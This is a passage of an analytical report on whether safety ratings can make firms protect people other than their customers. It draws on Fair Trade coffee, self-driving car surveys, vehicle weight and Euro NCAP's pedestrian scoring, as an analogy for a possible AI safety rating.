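Coffee is also an easy case for ethical labels. Shoppers choose it again every few weeks with the label in view, whereas a chatbot subscription renews automatically until someone cancels it. Large US coffee retailers usually charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for similar coffee, and the label did not make the coffee taste worse. Refusals, however, may make a chatbot seem worse value for money to people who use it often.

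Buyers who care about one kind of harm may be indifferent to another. *Seeking Socially Responsible Consumers* (2026) gives the example of someone who avoids animal products but ignores how a factory makes its goods. *Search Changes Consumers' Minds* (2026) cites a survey of 364 consumers in Portugal, most of whom considered themselves socially responsible. Labour and human rights concerned 31% of them, the environment 23% and animal welfare 17%, while 27% named all three. An AI rating that covers fraud and cyberattacks would have to compete with these older causes for buyers' attention, and the victims of fraud and cyberattacks are harder to picture than a coffee grower.

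### Cars that protect their owners

Protecting strangers is harder to sell when it puts the buyer at risk. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys asking US residents about a self-driving car that must either hit several pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants.

In the first survey, 76% said it would be more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined themselves in the car with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy it, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to save more people and 50 for one that would always protect them, though participants still tended to call the first car more moral.

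In a further survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The program that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people would like everyone else to own the car that minimises deaths while they ride in the one that protects them.

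Participants also did not want the government to solve the dilemma. Their median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 under a rule that required it to minimise casualties, compared with 59 without the rule. The researchers warn that such a rule might lead to more deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of cars that crash less often.

The surveys asked about hypothetical purchases of cars that nobody could yet buy, and the participants, recruited through an online work platform, did not necessarily represent the US public. The question was also extreme, since it asked buyers to accept their own death or a relative's, whereas an AI safeguard usually means a refused request for its user. The surveys are better evidence that a gap exists between moral approval and willingness to buy than of how large it would be for AI.

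Real car purchases suggest something similar. A heavier car protects the people inside it and endangers the people it hits. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds that Kill*, measured the danger to people in the other vehicle using more than ten million police accident reports from eight US states from 1989 to 2008. When the striking vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier, the risk of a death in the struck vehicle rose by 40% to 50%. According to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, about 19 in every 10,000 collisions were fatal. That version's main estimate was a 47% increase, which would raise the number to about 28.

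Anderson and Auffhammer found no sign that aggressive drivers choosing heavier cars, or rural crashes far from a hospital, explained the result. They estimated the total cost to other people, including pedestrians and cyclists, at $136 billion a year, or $586 per vehicle.

They also estimate that extra weight makes a car's buyer safer by roughly as much as it makes other people less safe. A buyer who valued strangers' lives as highly as their own would therefore have no safety reason to choose a heavier car. Yet the average car on US roads weighed about 530 pounds more in 2008 than in 1988.

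The law gives drivers little reason to take this harm into account. In an earlier version of *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) point out that drivers are liable only if negligent, and that even then few could pay for a death. At the time, 44 states required $25,000 or less in insurance coverage per injured person, while the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million in its cost-benefit analyses.

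The growth in weight does not prove that buyers were indifferent to other road users. Heavy cars also have more room, and cheap petrol in the late 1980s made them less expensive to run. Many buyers may not have known how much the extra weight endangered others. Researchers can use crash records to measure the harm, but not to learn what the same buyers would have chosen if they had seen a rating of it.

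### How many buyers might switch

The coffee label gives the most usable estimate, because shoppers spent their own money and the price stayed the same. At the stores' usual sales levels, the label raised sales of the two labelled coffees by about 2.6 pounds a week per store. The five main unlabelled coffees together sold about 49 pounds a week per store. If all the extra sales came from them, about 5% of their sales moved to the labelled coffees. The closest substitute lost 9% of its sales. For two sellers of equal size, as in the profit condition, the 10% rise in labelled sales would mean that up to 10% of the rival's buyers had switched.

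So perhaps 5% to 10% of buyers would switch if they saw the score when buying and gave up nothing by switching. If they had to look up the score and 45% didn't, the range would fall to about 3% to 6%. This adjustment is rough, because the people who avoid the information may be the ones who care least about it. If switching also meant a higher price or more refusals, the share could be close to zero among buyers like those of the cheaper blend.

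None of these studies observed a company's purchasing department or a government ministry, so they provide little evidence about the share of business contracts that would go to a different developer. For individual subscribers, a reasonable range is 0% to 10%, and the lower half is more likely with a separate score. The developer in the earlier example needed 8% to break even.

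## How Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection count toward five stars

From 1997 to 2008, Euro NCAP gave pedestrian protection its own star rating, separate from the one for people inside the car. In 2009 it combined everything into one rating but left the pedestrian tests and their points unchanged. The switch is therefore a useful but imperfect test of whether a combined rating gives firms more reason to protect people who are not their customers.

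### Who runs the programme

Euro NCAP published its first results in early 1997. According to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), many carmakers openly resisted independent crash tests at the time and said they could not afford to meet such expectations.

The programme's members are seven European governments, along with motoring and consumer organisations (Euro NCAP, 2023). Euro NCAP (2025) also lists insurance organisations among its backers, and it has rules for sponsoring tests. The programme's secretary general, van Ratingen (2025), put the number of supporting organisations at 16 and published ratings at more than 1,000 in the keynote address *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment*. In the third quarter of 2025, cars with a valid rating made up 78% of new registrations in the EU and the UK. Cars that Euro NCAP had never tested made up only 2%, so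 a carmaker can hardly avoid comparison by staying out.

People from government bodies, motoring clubs, consumer groups, test laboratories and Euro NCAP's own staff wrote the current rating scheme. No carmaker had a seat in the group, but industry does take part in the technical work. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, who included employees of Volvo Cars and the parts supplier Joyson Safety Systems, described the 2026 crash tests on behalf of Euro NCAP's working groups in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*.

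### How the head and leg tests work

*The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP* (Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues) describes what usually happens when the front of a car hits a pedestrian. The bumper strikes the leg, then the front edge of the bonnet hits the thigh, pelvis or chest. The upper body falls onto the bonnet, and finally the head hits the bonnet or the windscreen.

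Euro NCAP tests these impacts one at a time. A laboratory propels an artificial head or leg at the front of the car at a set speed and angle, rather than driving the car into a whole dummy. Two Chinese programmes, for example, propel an adult head at 40 km/h and 65 degrees to the horizontal, according to *Realistic Reference for Evaluation of Vehicle Safety Focusing on Pedestrian Head Protection*. When the combined rating began, Euro NCAP's adult head weighed 4.8 kg and its child head 2.5 kg.

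Sensors in the head record how violently it slows down, and engineers convert the readings into a number called the head injury criterion. A low number earns full points for that spot on the car and a high one earns nothing, with a sliding scale in between. In 2009 the pedestrian tests were worth 36 points in total:

- 24 for the head tests;
- 6 for the leg against the bumper;
- 6 for the upper leg against the bumper and the front edge of the bonnet.

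Engineers can earn points for head protection by leaving room for the bonnet to bend before a pedestrian's head reaches the engine, or by fitting a bonnet that springs up when the car hits someone. Neither measure protects the people in the car, so a selfish buyer has no reason to pay for either.

In 2013 Euro NCAP divided the large area that a pedestrian's head might hit into a grid. Ellway and colleagues explain that carmakers may supply predicted results for the grid, which Euro NCAP checks with physical tests. If a carmaker supplies no predictions, Euro NCAP relies only on its own measurements.

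### Twelve years of separate stars

Under the original scheme, 1 to 9 points earned one pedestrian star, 10 to 18 earned two, 19 to 27 earned three and 28 to 36 earned four. In 1997, 30% of the cars tested got one star and 70% got two. Strandroth and colleagues suggest that these early scores resulted more from coincidence than from deliberate engineering.

Ten years later, two stars was still the most common result. In 2007, 13% of cars got one star, 65% got two and 19% got three. The comparison is not exact, because in June 2002 Euro NCAP changed how it chose impact points and awarded marks.

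Protection for people inside the car had improved much more. In a Q&A about the new rating, Euro NCAP reported that 97% of the cars it tested in 2007 had earned four or five stars for adult occupants. New cars that Europeans bought in 2008 averaged 88% of the available occupant points, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). Euro NCAP complained in the same Q&A that only one manufacturer had ever earned four stars for pedestrian protection. This was probably Citroën, whose C6 scored 28 points in 2005.

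That score comes from a list of 203 cars in a German study, Pastor's *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP pedestrian*. At the other end of the list, the 2005 Jeep Grand Cherokee, the 2006 Hyundai Santa Fe and the 2007 Chrysler Voyager all scored 0. Euro NCAP had by then been publishing pedestrian stars for most of a decade, and their makers evidently thought they could sell cars without any.

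Euro NCAP said that carmakers pursued high adult occupant scores to attract customers and neglected areas where they could have saved other lives. The profit condition predicts this if few buyers switch out of concern for strangers. Pedestrian points may also have been harder or more expensive to earn. But some ordinary family cars scored 20 points or more, including the 2004 Citroën C4 with 22 and the 2006 Honda Civic with 24, so cost and difficulty cannot have ruled out a better average.

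### One rating with a minimum for pedestrians

In January 2009 Euro NCAP (2009) named the generally low pedestrian results as one of its strong reasons for a new rating. Its secretary general, van Ratingen, had presented the full design the year before. In *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP*, he explained that so many cars had top marks for protecting adult occupants that the stars no longer separated good cars from better ones. Those high marks also kept buyers from seeing the slower progress on pedestrian protection. He thought a single rating was the simplest advice to give buyers.

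The new rating had four parts, which Euro NCAP called boxes: adult occupants, child occupants, pedestrians, and "safety assist". The last box covered seatbelt reminders, speed limiters and electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid. Euro NCAP converted the points in each box to a percentage and took a weighted average:

overall score = 0.5 × adult + 0.2 × child + 0.2 × pedestrian + 0.1 × safety assist.

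Euro NCAP also considered equal weights of 25%, which would have avoided arguments about whose safety matters more. It chose the unequal weights for the introductory period after comparing how the two options would affect ratings. One aim was to make a new test for whiplash, a neck injury, count noticeably.

The weights alone would have put little pressure on carmakers to protect pedestrians. A car with perfect marks in the other three boxes and none for pedestrians would score 50 + 20 + 0 + 10 = 80%, the minimum overall score for five stars from 2012. Euro NCAP therefore also set minimum scores in each box for each star rating, called "balance criteria".

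Take an invented car that scores 95% for adults, 80% for children, 22% for pedestrians and 86% for safety assist. Its pedestrian result is 8 points out of 36, which would have earned one star under the old scheme. The overall score is

47.5 + 16 + 4.4 + 8.6 = 76.5%.

| | The car's score | Needed for five stars, 2009 | Needed for five stars, 2010 | Needed for five stars, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
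| Adult | 95% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Child | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Pedestrian | 22% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Safety assist | 86% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| **Stars awarded** | | **Four** | **Three** | **Two** |

In 2009 the car misses the five-star minimum for pedestrian protection by three percentage points but clears the four-star minimum of 15%, so it gets four stars. In 2010 four stars require 25% and three require 15%, so it gets three. Under the 2012 rules three stars require 25%, so it gets two. On its overall score alone, the car would have earned five stars in 2009 and 2010 and four in 2012. The pedestrian minimum therefore lowers its rating by one star in 2009 and by two in both 2010 and 2012.

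In 2009, the carmaker could have recovered the fifth star with one more pedestrian point. Under the 2012 rules it would need 14 more, for a total of 22. That may mean redesigning the front of the car, but the extra points would now add three stars to the advertised rating. In terms of the profit condition, the carmaker would gain buyers who want a five-star car for their own families, as well as the few who are thinking of pedestrians.

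Buyers who cared about pedestrians could still find the separate result, because Euro NCAP continued to publish a percentage for each area below the overall stars. But it stopped awarding stars for pedestrian protection and did not accept others' use of stars for it, so carmakers could no longer advertise five stars for adult occupants while leaving out one star for pedestrians.

### Why Euro NCAP phased it in

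To see how severe the new rules would be, van Ratingen applied them to cars that Euro NCAP had tested since 2005. Sixty of these had five stars for adult protection. The table shows how they would have fared if their makers had changed nothing.

| Rules applied | Five stars | Four stars | Three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 18 | 23 | 19 |
| 2010 | 4 | 38 | 18 |
| 2012 | 0 | 7 | 53 |

A car could also lose its fifth star for lacking stability control or for weak results in the whiplash test, so not all these losses were due to poor pedestrian protection. Many of the cars had never taken some of the new tests, so van Ratingen estimated their results and assumed how many had the new equipment. The simulation is best read as a measure of how much stricter the whole standard was becoming.

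The 2009 rules would also have given a fifth star to three of the 67 cars with four adult stars, because those three scored well enough in the other areas of the assessment.

If Euro NCAP had applied the 2012 rules at once, no car in the sample would have received five stars. It worried that such an abrupt change would confuse buyers and discourage carmakers from entering their cars. It considered introducing the final rules immediately and publishing the old ratings beside them, but did not pursue the idea. Instead, it raised the minimums in steps, which gave carmakers time to include pedestrian protection in their next designs. This also meant that cars with poor pedestrian protection could keep five stars for a few more years.

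### From the plan to the rules in force

Euro NCAP largely kept to this plan and later made parts of it stricter. Euro NCAP (2010) confirmed five-star minimums of 25% for 2009, 40% for 2010 and 60% for 2012. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2016) kept the 60% minimum but set the minimums for one, two and three stars well above those van Ratingen had planned.

| Minimum pedestrian score | 2009 plan | 2010 plan | 2012 plan | In force 2016–2019 |
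|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 25% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Four stars | 15% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Three stars | 10% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Two stars | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| One star | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The invented car, with 22% for pedestrians, would have had only one star by 2016. By then Euro NCAP had also stopped using the weighted average to award stars, and used it only to choose the best cars of the year. A car's stars now depended on its weakest box, measured against that box's own minimums, so extra points for adults could no longer earn a car more stars once it had met the adult minimum.

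Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2020) scheduled another increase in the five-star minimum, to 70%, for 2022, but the change seems to have come a year late. Euro NCAP (2020) amended its plans in June 2020, mainly because of the pandemic. GoAuto (2023) reported the 70% minimum among the changes for 2023 to 2025 at Euro NCAP's Australasian sister programme.

In one of the last rounds under the old boxes, Euro NCAP gave several cars between 82% and 87% for protecting "vulnerable road users". These later percentages measure something different from those of 2009, because under Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2023) a car could also earn points in this box for braking automatically for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A car with a hard bonnet and excellent automatic braking could therefore score higher than its bonnet alone would suggest.

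### What happened to the scores

Strandroth and colleagues report that the average pedestrian score rose from 16.8 points in 2009 to 19.1 in 2010. Under the old scheme, the 2009 average would have been a good two-star result, and the 2010 average would have barely earned three stars. They take the increase as a sign that carmakers were doing more engineering work on pedestrian protection. But different cars were tested each year, and European law had required some pedestrian protection in new models since 2005.

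The 2009 minimum of 25% for pedestrian protection was easy to meet. All 48 cars in Euro NCAP's summary of that year reached it, although the Volvo C30 did so by only one percentage point. Fourteen fell short of the 40% that five stars would require the next year, and only eight reached 60%. Most of the pressure on carmakers in 2009 must therefore have come from rules that had not yet taken effect. Carmakers plan new models years ahead, and they could see from the published timetable what those models would need.

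BMW's 5 Series shows how large an improvement was possible. In Pastor's list, the 2004 model has 2 points and the 2010 model has 28. The older car could have had at most two stars under the 2009 rules, and it would have missed even the one-star minimum planned for 2012. The newer car's score, almost 78%, was well above the five-star minimum for 2012.

Pastor lists scores but not designs, so the list does not show exactly what BMW's engineers changed. However, the leg tests were worth only 12 points in total, so at least 16 of the newer car's 28 points came from the head tests, where the older car had earned at most 2. The engineers must have made the areas that a head would hit much less dangerous, which a softer bumper could not have done.

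Not every new model improved. The Citroën C4's pedestrian score fell from 22 points in 2004 to 15 in 2010, still just enough for five stars under that year's minimum of 14.4. The old C4 had been unusually good for pedestrians when a high score brought little reward. One car proves little, but the new model's score is what one would expect from a company aiming only for five stars. A minimum score gives carmakers a strong reason to reach it and almost none to exceed it, unless they expect it to rise.

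### Buyers or arguments inside the company

Carmakers may have improved their cars because buyers wanted five stars. The ratings may also have strengthened the case for safety inside carmakers, even if few buyers paid attention to them.

For example, an engineer who wants more space under the bonnet to protect pedestrians might have to persuade colleagues who want a lower, sleeker front or a cheaper car. Those colleagues may not agree for the sake of pedestrian safety alone, but they might if their car would otherwise lose a star and their main rival's would not.

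Euro NCAP puts more emphasis on the market. Its *InReview 2025* describes a widespread effort among new brands to earn good ratings, which Euro NCAP takes as evidence that companies increasingly see a rating as essential for competing in Europe. Euro NCAP has an interest in believing this, and the brands' effort does not show how many sales a star adds.

The two explanations could both be true. Managers may fear losing sales over a missing star even if few buyers would leave, and that fear would be enough to change the car. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the scheme. If ratings work mainly through arguments inside companies, the gain from a better grade comes less from *b*, the buyers who switch for the headline rating, than from *E*, everything else the grade is worth to the company. A new rating could then succeed with very little public attention, if managers in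 the industry took it seriously.

### Pedestrians in the 2026 scheme

In 2026 Euro NCAP replaced the four boxes with four stages of an accident: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. It wanted to separate the roles of different safety features more clearly, and to give more weight to whether driver aids work reliably and whether drivers accept them. Each stage is worth 100 points, and the lowest-performing stage still determines the car's star rating.

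Euro NCAP no longer scores pedestrian protection separately. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) allots the head and leg tests 20 of the 100 points for crash protection, and counts automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists under crash avoidance. (For vans, half of the crash-protection points are for pedestrian and cyclist impacts.) Since five stars require 80 points for crash protection, a car with perfect marks for its occupants could reach that minimum with no points from the head and leg tests. The 2009 weights had the same weakness.

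Euro NCAP added two rules that close most of this gap. Its crash avoidance score includes 20 points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but a car can earn none of them unless it earns at least 10 of the 20 points in the head and leg tests. A car also cannot get five stars if every spot tested for one part of a pedestrian's or cyclist's body, such as an adult's head, is rated red, the worst result.

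In theory, a car can still earn five stars with weak pedestrian protection. Suppose it earns only 6 of the 20 points in the head and leg tests, or 30%, and avoids the all-red result. It can still reach 80 for crash protection with 74 of the 80 occupant points. It loses the 20 points for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists in frontal collisions, but 80 crash avoidance points are still available, and five stars require only 70 in 2026. From 2027 the requirement is 80, so the car would need every remaining point, although a rule that lets it move up to five surplus points between neighbouring stages would help slightly. Few carmakers are likely to find this easier than improving the bonnet.

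The tests have also changed. In a 2025 address, van Ratingen said that severe head injuries increasingly come from the pillars on either side of the windscreen, which are stiff because they hold up the roof. Euro NCAP now gives extra credit for making these pillars less dangerous. He also said that almost half of road casualties in the EU are vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

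Euro NCAP published the first results under these rules in July 2026, and both cars, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, earned five stars. In September the Cupra Raval scored 91% for crash protection but earned four stars with its standard equipment, because its scores of 58% for safe driving and 66% for crash avoidance were just below the five-star minimums of 60% and 70% (Euro NCAP, 2026). An optional safety pack raised both scores enough for the fifth star. *Euro NCAP 2026* (Hesse, 2026) reports that in the latest round, in November, nine of ten new cars earned five stars and the Nissan Leaf earned four.

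Under the old rules, 71% of the cars that Euro NCAP tested from 2023 to 2025 earned five stars. Euro NCAP is responding by continuing to raise the standard. The minimum for safe driving will rise to 70% in 2027 and 80% in 2028, and Euro NCAP is working on the next full revision, for 2029.

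## Did the pedestrian score change cars and reduce injuries?

The rise in pedestrian scores after 2009 matters only if pedestrians hit by high-scoring cars are less badly injured. Even if they are, carmakers might have made the same changes without the rating, because a European law on pedestrian protection took effect in 2005.

### Injuries in Sweden, Germany and the United States

Delaney and Cameron made the first comparison with real crashes in SARAC2, a project funded by the European Commission. They used police records from Great Britain, France and Germany to compare pedestrians hit by one-star and two-star cars. According to Strandroth and colleagues, Delaney and Cameron found no evidence that the stars were related to how badly people were hurt.

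The problem may have been the data rather than the cars. Pastor points out that SARAC2 covered few rated cars, all scored before Euro NCAP changed its tests in 2002. Strandroth and colleagues think that softer car fronts mainly prevent lasting disability, which police records do not measure. A study of life-threatening injuries alone would also have to rely on fast crashes, in which bonnet design makes little difference.

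Their own study used Swedish records that combine police reports, which identify the car, with hospital diagnoses, which describe the injuries. It covers 488 people hit by the front of a Euro NCAP-tested car between 2003 and 2010, on roads with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. The researchers used each person's injuries to estimate the risk of death or permanent impairment at three levels of severity. On the scale they used, losing a foot counts as a 9% impairment.

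| Average risk of death or permanent impairment | Hit by one-star car | Hit by two-star car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment of 1% or more | 48.6% | 40.5% | 17% lower |
| Impairment of 5% or more | 27.1% | 20.0% | 26% lower |
| Impairment of 10% or more | 14.8% | 9.2% | 38% lower |

The one-star cars averaged about 6 points out of 36 and the two-star cars about 14, so a fairly small difference in the test was associated with a large difference in expected disability. The study predicted disability from the patients' diagnoses, using other researchers' tables for car occupants, and did not track long-term recovery. The share of injuries that were serious or worse was also lower for the two-star cars, at 10% instead of 14%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only 13 of the 488 people were hit by three-star cars and none by a four-star car, so the study cannot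 show how well the best designs work.

On roads with limits of 70 or 90 km/h, pedestrians hit by the two groups of cars fared about equally badly. This is unsurprising, because the test imitates a collision at 40 km/h. It is also some evidence against the explanation that two-star cars merely attracted more careful drivers, because then the people they hit should have fared better on fast roads too. But this comparison includes only 73 pedestrians, too few to settle the matter.

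Pastor started with many more crashes, the 65,140 collisions between cars and pedestrians that German police recorded from 2009 to 2011. Pastor kept those in which a single car in a built-up area hit someone aged 6 to 64 who was crossing the road, because the car's design seemed most likely to matter in these crashes. In 7,576 of them, the car had a Euro NCAP score from after the 2002 change. Pastor then estimated how injuries varied with the score, adjusting for daylight and for engine type and size.

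For a daytime crash with a 1.6-litre petrol car, the pedestrian's risk of death was 0.58% if the car had 5 points and 0.37% if it had 22. The risk of a serious injury fell from 27.4% to 22.9%. As a rule of thumb, each additional point multiplies the risk of death by 0.975. A car with 22 points has nine more than a car with 13, so its risk relative to that car is

0.975^9 ≈ 0.80.

A pedestrian hit by the car that scores nine points higher is therefore about 20% less likely to die. Each point reduces the risk of serious injury by 1%, so nine points reduce it by about 9%. Nine points is roughly the gap between a car that would have just missed five stars in 2010 and one that would have just earned them in 2012, if it met the other requirements.

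Some of this benefit may come from the drivers. Pastor found that pedestrians hit by cars with bigger engines were less badly hurt, despite expecting the opposite because bigger engines leave less room under the bonnet. Pastor suspects that the owners of these cars are more careful and experienced drivers. If so, drivers may also differ between cars with high and low pedestrian scores. Pastor's final model also leaves out the car's age. Newer cars tend to have both higher scores and better brakes, and better brakes reduce the speed at which a car hits someone.

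The benefit also looks smaller when measured across all crashes. Pastor estimates that if every car on German roads had scored 22 points, pedestrian deaths would have fallen by 6% (56 of 953) and serious injuries by 9% (1,543 of 17,069). More than half of the pedestrians killed in Germany are 65 or older, an age group Pastor left out of the analysis, and many others die on rural roads, where cars are probably going too fast for a soft bonnet to save them.

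A larger Swedish study, which included cars with higher scores, supports the earlier one. *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* (2014) compares about 1,200 pedestrians injured by cars with low, medium or high scores. Between the low and high groups, injuries fell by 20% to 56%, depending on the measure of severity. The reduction was again not statistically significant for injuries that doctors classify as serious, but it was significant for every other measure. Head injuries that led to lasting impairment fell by 80% to 90%. Injuries to cyclists also fell, but only between the medium and high groups.

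American evidence points in the same direction, but there is much less of it. *Relationship between pedestrian headform tests and injury and fatality rates* (Mueller, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) ran Euro NCAP-style head tests on seven small cars and compared the results with police records from 14 US states. Depending on the model, between 2.2 and 4.0 of every 100 pedestrians hit were killed. Cars with better head scores tended to have lower injury rates, but the correlation of −0.6 was not statistically significant. With only seven cars, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 to pass the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

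All these studies compare people hit by different cars, so none can rule out differences in drivers or speeds. However, studies using different kinds of records in three countries found that higher scores went with milder injuries. In Sweden, the reduction was greatest for the head, which accounts for most of Euro NCAP's pedestrian points. Carmakers therefore probably did not earn their points mainly by gaming the test.

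### What engineers changed

The people who carry out the tests have also seen the cars change. *Trends in Pedestrian Protection for Vehicles Rated by Australasian NCAP*, by Michael Paine and three colleagues (2019), draws on years of testing for ANCAP, the Australasian sister programme of Euro NCAP. They report that many carmakers have appointed engineers who specialise in pedestrian protection and often attend the tests.

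Most of the improvement in head protection has come from softer bonnets with more room beneath them. To make that room, engineers have lowered or moved hard parts such as batteries, engine intakes and the towers that hold the suspension. They have put collapsible plastic behind the rear edge of the bonnet, where a stiff metal wall used to support it. To protect legs, they have added foam behind the bumper and a low rail that keeps the leg from bending under the car. Headlights now often have plastic lenses and breakaway mounts.

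Few of these changes are expensive if engineers plan them early. Paine and colleagues cite British research from 2006 that put the cost of meeting the international pedestrian standard at €27 for a small family car and €47 for a large SUV. Suppose, for illustration, that a carmaker earns a margin of €1,000 on each small car. Under the profit condition, it would break even on the €27 if the better grade attracted 2.7% of its rival's buyers. Yet most carmakers did not make the changes in the years when pedestrian protection had its own stars. Either even fewer buyers than that were choosing cars for the sake of pedestrians, or managers believed so. However, the estimate leaves out some costs, such as limits on styling, and a five-star score requires more than the standard does.

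### The European law

Legislation could also explain the better scores. A European directive adopted in 2003 required pedestrian protection in new car models introduced from October 2005 with a maximum loaded weight of up to 2.5 tonnes. In 2009, when Euro NCAP began counting pedestrian protection toward its overall stars, the United Nations published an international regulation on the same subject, and Europe adopted it. A carmaker that improved a model around that time may have been responding to either the rating or the law.

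Euro NCAP's tests and the directive's were also both based on the work of a committee of European safety researchers, so a bonnet redesigned for the law would score better in the rating too. Euro NCAP had been using such tests for eight years when the directive took effect, and this experience may have made the law easier to pass. If so, part of the law's effect would be due to the rating.

Pastor tried to separate the two by using German approval numbers, which happened to change format in October 2005, to identify the cars that had to meet the directive. Pastor found no significant difference in injuries between cars that complied with the directive's first phase and cars that did not.

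This is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because Pastor's model already accounted for each car's Euro NCAP score. It compared complying and non-complying cars with the same score. If the directive made bonnets softer and softer bonnets raised the scores, the model would attribute the benefit to the score. The finding shows only that compliance added nothing detectable beyond what the Euro NCAP test measured. Pastor could test this only on cars that had scores, and 75% of them complied, which left fairly few non-complying cars for comparison. Pastor concludes that the effects of the rating and the law are generally difficult to distinguish in crash data.

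A five-star Euro NCAP rating appears to have required more pedestrian protection than the law did. Paine and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that a car which only just passes the international regulation would score about 18 points out of 36. From 2012, Euro NCAP required 21.6 for five stars. A carmaker that cared only about the law could have stopped at about 18, so the law is a poor explanation for scores well above that. However, carmakers usually leave a margin for error when they design for a legal limit, which could account for a few of the extra points.

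### Australia had the ratings but not the law

Australia helps separate the effect of the rating from that of a law, because it comes close to having had only the rating. ANCAP adopted Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests in 2000, and Paine and colleagues calculate that the average score rose from 7.5 points in 2001–2002 to 25 in 2017. The improvement was probably a little greater than the scores suggest, because changes to the tests, especially in 2010, made points harder to earn.

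Australian law did not require any of this. In 2011 the transport department recommended making the UN regulation compulsory, but the government withdrew the proposal. The World Health Organization noted in 2018 that Australia had signed the regulation but was not enforcing it.

However, Australia imports most of its cars, and carmakers had usually designed these models for sale in Europe or Japan as well, so Australian pedestrians benefited from foreign laws. About half of ANCAP's ratings even relied on Euro NCAP's tests. The protection was not always identical, since some carmakers fitted pop-up bonnets as standard in Europe but not in Australia, and some Australian owners add steel bars to the front of their cars. But for most models, European law could explain softer bonnets in Australia just as well as Australian ratings could.

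The timing also shows that Australian stars cannot explain the whole rise. ANCAP first required a minimum pedestrian score for its overall stars in 2012. A car needed only 9.5 points for five stars that year and 18.5 in 2014. The average had already reached 17 or 18 by 2012, so more than half of the improvement came before a low pedestrian score could reduce a car's Australian star rating.

The rise from 18 points in 2011 to 25 in 2017 is better evidence that ratings improved cars, because it took the average well above what the UN regulation required anywhere. Paine and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the rating programmes in Europe, Japan and Australia. By Pastor's rule, seven points would reduce a pedestrian's risk of death by about 16% and the risk of serious injury by about 7%. These rough estimates of what ratings may have added to the law's effect assume that Pastor's German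 results apply in Australia and that a point meant the same thing throughout. They could be too low, since ratings may also have contributed to some of the earlier improvement.

Paine and colleagues estimate the reduction in serious injuries over the whole period at 21% in their abstract and 29% in their conclusion. Pastor's rule gives 16% for the same 17.5 points. The higher estimates rely partly on studies that compared older cars with newer ones without considering their pedestrian scores, so other improvements in cars and roads may have inflated these estimates.

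In Australia, a large buyer also strengthened a rating. In 2012 the mining company BHP began to require five stars for its own light vehicles and for those contractors used on its sites. BHP's main concern was presumably its workforce, but the pedestrian minimum meant it was also buying protection for people its drivers might hit. Paine and colleagues think this probably improved the types of vehicle mining companies usually buy, though they do not measure the effect.

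Those vehicles include the tall pickups and off-roaders that carmakers said could not do well in pedestrian tests. ANCAP accepted this argument at first and gave high vehicles until 2017 to reach the 18.5-point minimum. Soon after it published that timetable in 2011, the Australian-designed Ford Ranger, a pickup, earned the highest pedestrian score Euro NCAP had yet given any vehicle, according to Paine and colleagues. The industry had overstated the difficulty, but ANCAP could not easily have known this until one company tried to make a pickup that scored well.

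### American cars without either

The United States long had neither a pedestrian rating nor a law requiring softer car fronts, so it gives some idea of what carmakers do without either.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ran Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests on nine vehicles, including cars, a minivan, SUVs and pickups. Some were global models, also sold in Europe, and the others were made mainly for the US market. According to a summary republished by Safe Home Alabama (2019), the worst global model scored higher than the best of the others, and the global models did better in every size class. NHTSA had expected this, because only the global models were likely to have structures under the bonnet designed to protect pedestrians.

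Nine vehicles are a small sample, but the result is hard to explain by general progress in car design. Companies selling cars in the United States had access to the same engineering knowledge as those in Europe, and were often the same companies. American buyers' concern for pedestrians does not seem to have been enough to bring about the change either. Something in the foreign markets made the difference, but we cannot tell from this comparison whether it was the rating or the law, since Europe had both.

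The American versions of global models did noticeably worse than the European ones when an artificial lower leg struck the bumper. NHTSA suggests that this may be due to an American rule that limits damage to bumpers in minor collisions. A stiff bumper saves the owner a repair bill but is worse for a pedestrian's knee. In the upper leg tests, the two versions of the ordinary cars did equally well.

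National death figures are a poor guide to the effect of car design, although they seem to show a similar pattern. Between 2001 and 2021, deaths among people in passenger vehicles in the United States fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose by 51%, from 4,901 to 7,388, according to NHTSA's decision to start testing (NHTSA 2024). In Germany, by Pastor's count, the number of pedestrians killed by cars fell by 40% between 2001–2003 and 2009–2011. Matthew Avery, Euro NCAP's director of strategic development, told WardsAuto that pedestrian protection in American cars is well below European standards and that casualties will keep rising until this changes.

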